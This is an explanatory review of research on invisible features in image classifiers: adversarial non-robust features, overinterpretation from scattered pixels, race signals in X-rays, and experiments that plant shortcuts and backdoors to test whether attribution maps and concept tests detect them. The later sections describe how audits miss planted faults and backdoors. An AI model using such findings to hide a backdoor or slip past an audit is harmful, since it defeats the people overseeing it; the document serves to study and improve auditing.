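Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Take a task with two classes, where the right answer *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the right answer on average:

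E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than 0.

It is robust if it stays useful when an opponent makes the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes too small to see:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ greater than 0,

where the minimum runs over every δ in Δ. A useful, non-robust feature helps on ordinary images, but the opponent can make it point to the wrong answer.

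A feature can be both very useful and very fragile, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each of a picture's 10,000 pixels is 0.03 units brighter than a midpoint if the picture shows a cat and 0.03 units darker if it shows a dog. Each pixel also varies independently by about 1 unit for other reasons. A single pixel gives the right answer only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the random variation to 0.01 units, so the average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But if an opponent darkens every pixel of a cat picture by 0.06 units, the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Nobody would notice the change, because it is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in each pixel. Making a cat's ears look like a dog's would require a visible change.

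Ordinary training gives a network no reason to prefer the ears to the faint differences in brightness.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features in real photographs carry information about the correct label. For each photograph in the training set, they picked a different class, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the photograph as that class, and labelled it accordingly. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on the altered photographs and new labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

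In one version, the researchers chose the new class at random, so a photograph's label had almost no connection with what a person could see in it. In another, they used a fixed scheme, in which every dog might be labelled "cat". Under that scheme, a network that relied only on visible content would learn to call dogs cats and would get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
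|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels changed by a fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The new networks scored far higher, even though a person would consider every photograph in their training set mislabelled.

This is strong evidence that the invisible patterns are more than quirks of the training images, because they also worked on photographs that neither network had trained on. The result for the fixed scheme is especially convincing because any visible information in the alterations would have lowered the score. With random labels, a little visible information could have slipped in and raised the score, and a follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found a small amount of such information.

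Critics objected that the new network was partly copying the old one, which had been trained on correct labels and was used to determine how to alter each photograph. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that changes so small could pass on only non-robust features. The reply seems right, though it doesn't settle whether a network trained differently would have found the same features useful.

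The experiment does not show how much an ordinary network relies on these features when it can also use ears and tails. It also does not show that these features cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues point to another researcher who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the features might not be predictive in photographs from elsewhere.

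The results help explain why an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered photographs. After ordinary training, the designs that had learned most from those photographs were also fooled most often by alterations made for the original network. Networks that share a non-robust feature can therefore make the same mistake.

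### Confident answers from scattered pixels

Networks can also find evidence in unaltered pictures where people see none. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, hid a picture's pixels a few at a time, always choosing the ones that could be hidden with the least drop in the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, networks were on average still at least 99% confident when fewer than 5% of the pixels remained, which is about 50 coloured dots on a blank background. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

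The table gives their results for one design of network, along with the average for four people who tried to classify 100 such fragments.

| Classifier | What it was shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on whole pictures | Whole pictures | 95.2% |
| The same | The 5% of pixels chosen by the method above | 94.8% |
| The same | A random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| New network trained on chosen pixels | Chosen pixels | 95.0% |
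| New network trained on random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3% |
| People | Chosen pixels | 19.2% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns, since a new network can learn from them and apply what it learned to new pictures. The 95% figure probably overstates how much information the pixels themselves contain. The method chose them using a network that had processed the whole picture, so the positions of the surviving pixels may reveal that network's answer. The random pixels avoid this problem, and a network trained on them still classified half the pictures correctly, five times the rate expected from guessing.

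A network that can classify a picture confidently from a fragment may rely little on that fragment when it is given the whole picture, just as someone who can recognise a friend by voice alone may normally go by the face. But the fragments show that the network's confidence is a poor guide to whether the object is present. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, a network could confidently identify a traffic light from patches of sky. It could also identify a pizza from the edge of the plate and the table, which suggests that it might report a pizza on any table with something round on it.

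Different networks depended on different fragments. When Carter and colleagues gave one network's fragments to another network of the same design, the second network classified only 25.8% of them correctly. This is a further sign of underspecification, and an auditor who found one network's fragments would therefore learn little about another network.

Both research teams conclude that if a network relies on pixels that look meaningless to people, an accurate explanation of its answer will look meaningless too. An explanation method that favours sensible-looking regions may therefore reassure users by misdescribing the network.

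### Race in medical images

The experiments with photographs used features that researchers had isolated on purpose, but in medicine, researchers found a signal that radiologists did not know was there. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUC for each group was between 0.97 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from the collections used in training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks also did well on chest CT scans (up to 0.96) and less well on mammograms (0.81).

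Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a foundation model with three radiologists, who had over ten years' experience, on 480 chest X-rays. Demographic details predicted from the model's representations were more accurate than the radiologists' judgments.

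Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category rather than a biological one, so the networks must have been using something correlated with it. The team tested several candidates.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | at most 0.61 |
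| Different diseases | Use only X-rays with no disease found | about 0.94 |
| Denser bones | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Several together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these explains a score above 0.95, but the tests are less decisive than they look. Body-mass index doesn't capture where the fat and muscle are, which an X-ray shows. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible after they removed the brightest parts. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, so disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

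The researchers also tried to destroy the signal. One filter removed the broad shapes from the X-rays and left only fine detail. The networks still predicted race well, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Another filter removed fine detail, and performance dropped only once the picture was badly blurred. Networks did better than chance even on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole.

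A hospital could cover a metal token, but it has no obvious way to remove a signal present in every part of the image and at every level of detail. Attribution maps did not help Gichoya and colleagues because no region consistently mattered. Explanation methods can also miss a faint blur, even one that researchers added on purpose.

### Where the race signal comes from

Gichoya and colleagues thought the signal for race was unlikely to come from the way staff take X-rays. The networks could predict race at several hospitals, and in two of the collections all patients had gone through the same process at the same locations. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment could also predict race.

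A later paper, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), traced part of the signal for race to the settings and positions used to take the images, and reported that correcting for them reduced underdiagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes the view position, such as whether the beam passes from front to back or back to front, as a major contributor. If staff x-ray patients of one race in bed more often than patients of another, the view becomes a clue to race. The same difference could exist at many hospitals, so a model's success at several of them does not rule out this explanation.

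Other researchers predicted race with an AUC of 0.77 using only a count of the pixels at each brightness level. The count doesn't show the shape or position of any body part, though differences in bodies as well as in exposure could affect it.

Ultrasound videos of the heart gave a different result from X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could accurately predict age and sex from the videos, including at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Nobody has yet fully explained how networks predict race from X-rays.

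### Whether diagnostic networks use race

A network that can predict race when trained to do so may not use race when trained to find disease. Whether it does matters because X-ray networks have wrongly called sick Black patients healthy more often than sick White patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* focuses on this kind of error because patients wrongly called healthy may go untreated. If the networks are using race as a shortcut, preventing that might close the gap.

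Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, concluded that diagnostic networks use demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 networks on one collection of X-rays, varying the settings and methods. They froze each network's internal representation and measured how well a new final layer could predict age, sex or race from it. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race in networks diagnosing fluid around the lungs.

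*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a method that looks for a link between how strongly a network encodes an attribute and how unfair its predictions are. But some other property of the networks could increase both. Groups of patients also differ in age and illness, a problem that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Sutariya and Petersen report that the racial gaps tended to disappear once Glocker's team had accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

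Removing the information and measuring what changes is a more direct test. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with six foundation models' representations of 230,697 X-rays. They subtracted the part of each representation that a linear formula could predict from the patient's race, then retrained a simple classifier to find disease.

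| Attribute | How well it could be read (AUC) | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to decode from the classifiers' representations than race, but removing it reduced their performance 12 times as much. The classifiers did not need a linear race signal to make accurate diagnoses. They may still have used one before the researchers removed it, then switched to other clues when retrained. A more flexible network could also recover race from the altered representations with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to linear use of race.

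Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased linear information about age, sex and race together and measured the gaps between groups in how often a network called patients with disease healthy. With representations from one foundation model, BiomedCLIP, the gap between patients under 40 and the reference group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no change. With another model, RAD-DINO, the racial gap fell only from 10.6 to 9.6 points. These results are better evidence that the networks used age than that they used race, although erasing all three attributes at once makes it hard to say which was responsible.

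In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) trained a network to make its disease representations less dependent on demographic information. The average gap in error rates between groups fell from 15.41% to 10.86%, and AUC dropped slightly. Their method also changed how the network compared patients from different groups, so the improvement does not show that the original network had been using race.

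Some networks also encode much less information about race than Gichoya's results might suggest. Sutariya and Petersen trained diagnostic networks on frontal X-rays only, with other precautions, and could then predict race from the networks' representations with an AUC of only 0.62 to 0.64. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 at an outside hospital but did not change it at the original hospital. The cropping hardly affected diagnosis.

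The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that diagnostic networks often carry information about race and that their accuracy depends on it very little. It is still unclear whether they use this information in ways that harm particular patients. Making a network fair at one hospital does not guarantee that it will be fair at another. Yang and colleagues compared 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, and in five of them the networks that were fairer on data like their training data tended to be less fair on data from elsewhere.

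### Real patterns and lens flares

Buckner thinks that researchers arguing about adversarial examples had considered only two possibilities. Either the invisible patterns were noise, or they were real features of the world that networks could detect and people could not. He adds that they could also be artefacts, meaning regular patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world.

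A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. Its bright shapes reliably indicate that a strong light was shining towards the lens, although they are not objects in the scene. Another of Buckner's examples comes from mathematics. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding together smooth waves. If the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the height of the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. Engineers can use the overshoot to find when the signal jumped, but they would be wrong to take it for the signal's true level.

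A pattern that people cannot see can also be real. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, so feathers that look dull to a person may be vivid to another bird. The contrast is in the feathers whether or not people can see it. Buckner suggests that networks may succeed at tasks such as predicting protein shapes because they detect complicated patterns of this kind. If so, scientists who refused to use anything they could not understand would give up knowledge.

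A real pattern and an artefact may predict equally well on held-out data but deserve different degrees of trust, because different changes will break them. If the race signal in X-rays came from anatomy, it should survive the purchase of a new scanner, but if it came from exposure settings, it could vanish or reverse when a hospital changed them. A user who knows where an artefact comes from can predict when it will fail, and may be able to correct for it or even use it, as weather forecasters use changes in the frequency of radar echoes to measure speed. Buckner advises being suspicious of an unexplained pattern, even one that predicts well, until someone has worked out its origin.

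### Green, grue and the choice of features

Buckner connects this to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain time and blue after it. If that time is the start of 2040, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" is therefore equally good evidence for "all emeralds are grue". But the first statement implies that emeralds will be green in 2041, while the second implies that they will be blue.

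Almost everyone expects green emeralds, and the puzzle is what justifies this. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue before 2040 and green afterwards. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before 2040 and bleen afterwards", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we have long used it successfully to make predictions.

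Likewise, the first hospital's films equally support the invented rules "follow the lung shadow" and "follow the hospital tag". People prefer the shadow rule because they already know something about lungs and tags.

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people to notice certain similarities, such as a shared green colour, because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust the features that seem natural to us. Buckner points out that non-robust features have no such backing, since people do not notice them. But he adds that Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow our instinctive sense of similarity and keep whatever features gave the best predictions. Evolution did not prepare anyone to read X-rays or predict how proteins fold, so in those fields a feature's strangeness to us is weak evidence against it.

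The comparison with grue is limited because a developer can often collect images now that separate two features, whereas no emerald examined before 2040 can separate "green" from "grue". But when people cannot see a feature, it is hard to know which images to collect.

### Testing for artefacts

Buckner proposes looking for artefacts by triangulation, as sociologists do when they study the same question with several imperfect methods. If the same pattern appears in networks trained in quite different ways, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one training method.

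Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They followed Ilyas and colleagues in making sets of images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on these images with ordinary labels and with three methods that need no labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. For each method, they divided the accuracy of a network trained on these images by that of a network trained on normal ones.

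On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, non-robust features kept 64.5% of normal accuracy when the networks learned from labels, but only 14.1% with a method that learns to remove noise from pictures and 7.4% with one that compares altered copies of the same picture. Robust features kept at least 67% with every method. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and contain little real information.

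Their result suggests that these features are more like lens flares than the colours of feathers. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers extracted the features using networks trained with labels, and other methods may be unable to detect them. Most people's eyes can't detect the bird's extra colours either, yet those colours are real. Agreement between methods would not prove that a pattern was real, since every kind of network trained on X-rays from Zech's two hospitals could have found the metal token.

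Buckner admits that it is also hard to say what counts as an artefact. The overshoot in a heart signal helps a doctor who is timing the beats but is an error for one who is measuring voltage. If the race signal comes partly from the position of the X-ray machine, it is an artefact of the imaging, but the network has still correctly detected something in the image. In either case, a user needs to know which change in the equipment, the patients or the training would make the pattern fail, and that question has an answer even if "artefact" has no exact definition.

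People can sometimes detect these patterns, at least partly. Buckner describes experiments in which volunteers looked at strange adversarial images and guessed, much more often than chance, which labels networks had given them. Some of what looks like alien perception may be a network classifying an image by what it resembles, without the further step of determining what it actually shows.

### Whether better networks rely on such patterns less

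The problem may not disappear as networks improve. Developers can make a network harder to fool by training it on the most damaging small changes to each image. Ilyas and colleagues found that this discourages the use of non-robust features. They also found that networks trained in the ordinary way on images rebuilt from a robust network's features gained much of its resistance. But when Li and colleagues used a stronger attack on networks trained this way, they found only limited resistance, and networks trained on the same images without labels had hardly any.

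A network that resists small changes to its input can still rely on patterns people cannot see. Carter and colleagues examined a network trained to resist adversarial changes and found that it, too, was confident about meaningless fragments. The definitions allow this because a few scattered pixels can count as a robust feature if only a visible change to them would affect the prediction.

The evidence on larger networks is less direct, because these experiments did not vary size while holding everything else constant. In Askari and Golnari's study, RAD-DINO was better than BiomedCLIP at diagnosis and also carried more information about race (AUC 0.78 versus 0.68). Richer representations may carry more information of every kind, including unwanted information. Kim and colleagues found that differences between their six models did not help explain how much diagnoses depended on a patient's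 attributes, but six models are too few to rule out an effect of size.

Averaging the answers of several networks and randomly hiding a fifth of the pixels during training and testing both worked better in Carter's experiments. Each increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, and neither required the developers to know which patterns they were disrupting. For one network design, hiding pixels lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on pictures with blur, noise and other distortions.

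## Planted shortcuts as a test of explanation methods

Researchers need to suspect a feature before they can stress-test a network for it, and they developed explanation methods partly to identify such features. These methods are hard to check because nobody knows the true rule of an ordinary network. Several teams have therefore trained networks to use a shortcut they chose, then tested whether an explanation revealed it.

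### Maps, concepts and training examples

The simplest attribution maps score each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes when the pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added.

The gradient can be zero for a feature that produced the whole answer. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as a shadow's darkness rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For a film with a darkness of 2, a slightly lighter or darker shadow changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by following a straight path from a baseline image *b*, often completely black, to the actual image *x*. The score for pixel *i* is

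(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα,

where *f* is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5 and the shadow scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. That is the full difference between the output for this film and the output for the baseline. The scores from integrated gradients always add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

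A concept test measures whether a property that the auditor can name affects the network's answers. In the best-known version, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the auditor collects some pictures that have the property, such as a hospital tag, and some that don't. The auditor runs both sets through the network and fits a flat boundary between their activations in one layer. The direction *v* perpendicular to the boundary stands for "more tag". If *h*(*a*) is the network's score for a class when the layer has activations *a*, the product ∇*h*(*a*) · *v* measures how quickly that score rises as the activations move along *v*. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this product is positive.

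Influence ranking traces a prediction back to the training examples behind it. Removing one example and retraining would show how much it mattered, but this is far too slow to do for every example. Influence functions estimate the effect instead:

*I*(*x*ₜ, *x*ᵢ) = −∇ℓ(*x*ₜ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*x*ᵢ).

Here ℓ is the error on an example, ∇ℓ describes how that error changes with each weight, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. The result estimates how the error on the test image *x*ₜ would change if the training image *x*ᵢ counted for more. An auditor who ranks the training images by this estimate for a tagged film, and finds tags on nearly all the top ones, has reason to suspect that the network relies on the tag.

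### The watermark on the horse photographs

Attribution maps had an early and famous success with photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models that recognised objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that uses statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate on held-out photographs.

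The researchers drew maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and passes it back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit's share goes to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. For the neural network, the highest scores fell on the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a watermark naming their source. Researchers had worked with this collection for almost a decade without noticing the watermarks.

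Lapuschkin's team then edited the photographs and confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier used the watermark, as the map had suggested. Cutting the watermark out lowered the classifier's "horse" score considerably but hardly changed the neural network's. Pasting a watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Reading maps one at a time is slow, so the team also developed SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which sorts the maps for a whole class into groups that look alike. It found four groups for horses. The scores fell on a horse and rider in one group, on wooden hurdles in another, and on the watermark in the other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square pictures, so the photographs were padded at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs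 was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The horse case shows that a map can expose a shortcut, but not how often maps miss one. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set out to measure this. They trained networks to estimate a child's bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For each task, they added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They classed the blur as a signal people would not see.

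To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they took pictures without it that the network did not assign to the chosen class *j*, added the signal, and counted how often the answer switched to *j*:

spurious score = P(*f*(*x* with signal) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j*).

They called a network "spurious" if this score was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They could then compare the explanations of a network that certainly used the shortcut with those of one that did not. Their three measures are similarity scores:

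- The known-signal measure compares the shortcut network's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two networks' maps of pictures without the signal. A high score is bad, because an auditor who had only such pictures would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of pictures with the signal. A high score is bad here too, because a network that ignores the signal looks like one that uses it.

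The researchers compared maps using a standard index of visual similarity, and read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for bone age. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
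|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

### Shortcuts that the explanations missed

All four kinds of map marked the tag fairly well in pictures that contained one, but none marked the blur well, even in pictures that contained it. The known-signal score for the blur was never above 0.35 in any of the three tasks.

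An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such an auditor. Their results clearly support this for guided backpropagation, which produced similar maps for the two networks. The other methods produced maps that were only weakly similar. But two healthy networks may also produce different maps, an auditor seldom has a healthy copy for comparison, and differences between maps of a picture without a tag could not point to the tag.

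Concept tests had a similar weakness. When the researchers tested for each shortcut by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only for six regions of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the shortcut networks' results from a normal network's. They also tried ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and proposes its own concepts. It separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only a quarter of the pictures they tested, and segmentation did not work for the stripes or the blur.

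The results of influence ranking depended on the test picture. For a picture with the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also had the signal when the network used the shortcut than when it did not. A common check on influence rankings was misleading for anyone who did not know the signal. The check counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test picture, and a high count is supposed to be reassuring. The count was higher in the shortcut networks, which makes sense because only one class had the signal, so a ranking dominated by images with the signal is dominated by that class.

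The researchers also tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and told one group that the dog-breed models might rely on spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, with warning | Shortcut model, with warning |
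|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, each type of explanation lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influential examples lowered the rating of the normal model just as much. Participants rejected the shortcut model only when they had both a warning and TCAV scores. Other experiments have tested how clinicians use explanations, and clinicians at least know what a disease should look like.

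Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, gave the methods an easier task and a wider range of faults. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds, and assembled 24 altered ones. An explanation method had only to show that an altered network was unusual. For each picture *x*, they calculated

*A* = (average distance from the altered network's explanation to the normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones),

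using a measure of distance that agrees well with human judgements of visual similarity. A method detected a network if its average *A* over 50 random pictures was higher than that of every normal network.

They tested two of the maps described above and two versions of Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of a picture. They also tested caricatures, which are pictures generated to exaggerate what one layer of the network responds to.

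| Alteration | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM (both versions) | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy, restyled or adversarially changed pictures | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Planted backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed in a corner | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

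The methods did well on the first row, but most of those networks had noticeably lower accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed them. The other alterations hardly affected accuracy in most cases. No method was best at finding both printed numbers and backdoors, which are hidden responses to particular triggers. Nothing detected the networks trained without images of a backpack, an academic gown or a Welsh springer spaniel, or the one trained on blurred faces, except that a few methods or single layers detected one of these networks with two other measures of distance.

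The choice of pictures may partly explain this, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 50 random pictures have about a 95% chance of including none from the missing class. Denain and Steinhardt therefore also tested the methods on a mix of 40 pictures that should trigger the unusual behaviour and 40 that should not, measuring whether *A* was higher for the first group. For the missing classes, the methods still did little better than chance, with only 2 of 33 AUCs above 0.7.

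On this test, the four kinds of attribution map had AUCs between 0.94 and 1.00 for backdoors. Integrated gradients had detected only one of the six backdoored networks from ordinary pictures, but it could pick out a picture with the trigger once somebody supplied one. Maps had likewise marked the hospital tag when the tag was there. The maps did less well with the printed numbers, even though these were also visible and in a fixed place. For the network trained with a number on every picture, integrated gradients had an AUC of 0.42.

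Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the task easier than a real audit by providing 12 healthy copies of the network for comparison, which real auditors don't have. They did this so that failure would be strong evidence against a method, even though success would prove little. They call the practice of planting faults to check an audit "counterauditing", and researchers have since used it in audits of language models.

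### Shortcuts that were not there

A map can also suggest a shortcut that the network does not use. Adebayo and colleagues found signs of this when they compared a normal network's maps of tagged pictures with the ideal map for a network that relied on the tag. In the dog-breed task, gradient maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, matched the ideal slightly better (0.76) than maps from the network that used it (0.71). An auditor could not have told from these maps which network relied on the tag. TCAV produced fewer false alarms.

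Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment around this problem. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each set and tested them on all three kinds of picture, with these AUCs:

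| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on 50% of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| 50% of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first network had learned the shortcut, since it did best when the watermark indicated a dog and much worse when it did not. The second did about equally well regardless of the watermark. If attribution maps revealed what a network had learned, they should have assigned the watermark much more importance in the first network than in the second.

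The researchers tested this with five attribution methods. They made two versions of every test picture, with and without the watermark. For each version, they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it for all three kinds of network. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained.

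| Method | Watermark present in the test picture (all networks) | Watermark present (80/20 and 50/50 networks only) | Which of those two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 68% | 2% |
| LRP (ε version) | 67% | 70% | 3% |
| LRP (αβ version) | 54% | 67% | 3% |

The maps depended strongly on whether the image contained a watermark, but hardly on whether the network had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no trained network, produced similar pictures.

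Clark and colleagues then reversed the number code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. A person would see no difference, and the networks classified about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP, the watermarked area now received less importance than the same area without the watermark. The formula for integrated gradients may explain why the number code matters. Its first factor is zero for any pixel equal to the baseline, so that pixel always scores zero, however much the network relies on it.

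In another experiment, the researchers made brightness the shortcut for telling animals from vehicles. The AUC of the network that learned this shortcut fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when brightness stopped being informative. Most maps again followed the brightness of the test picture, whichever network they came from. Deconvolution gave more importance to altered brightness only in the network that had learned from it, as an auditor would want, but it had not made this distinction with the watermark.

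Arguably, some of these were not false alarms. An attribution map is supposed to show what affected a particular answer, and a watermark can affect the answer of a network that never saw one in training. The bottom row of the accuracy table suggests that this happened, because that network became less accurate when watermarks appeared. A network trained on the balanced set may also use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it. Clark and colleagues accept this, and point out that correcting such a network could make it less accurate. The map would still mislead an auditor looking for shortcuts, because it looks the same in the harmless case and the harmful one.

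Suppose that 10 of 100 networks use a hospital tag as a shortcut, and that maps highlight the tag in all 10 of them and in 80 of the other 90. If an auditor sees a highlighted tag, the chance that the network uses it as a shortcut is 10 in 90, or 11%, up from 10% before the auditor looked. A highlighted tag is therefore almost worthless as evidence of a shortcut, even though the maps highlight the tag in every network that uses it.

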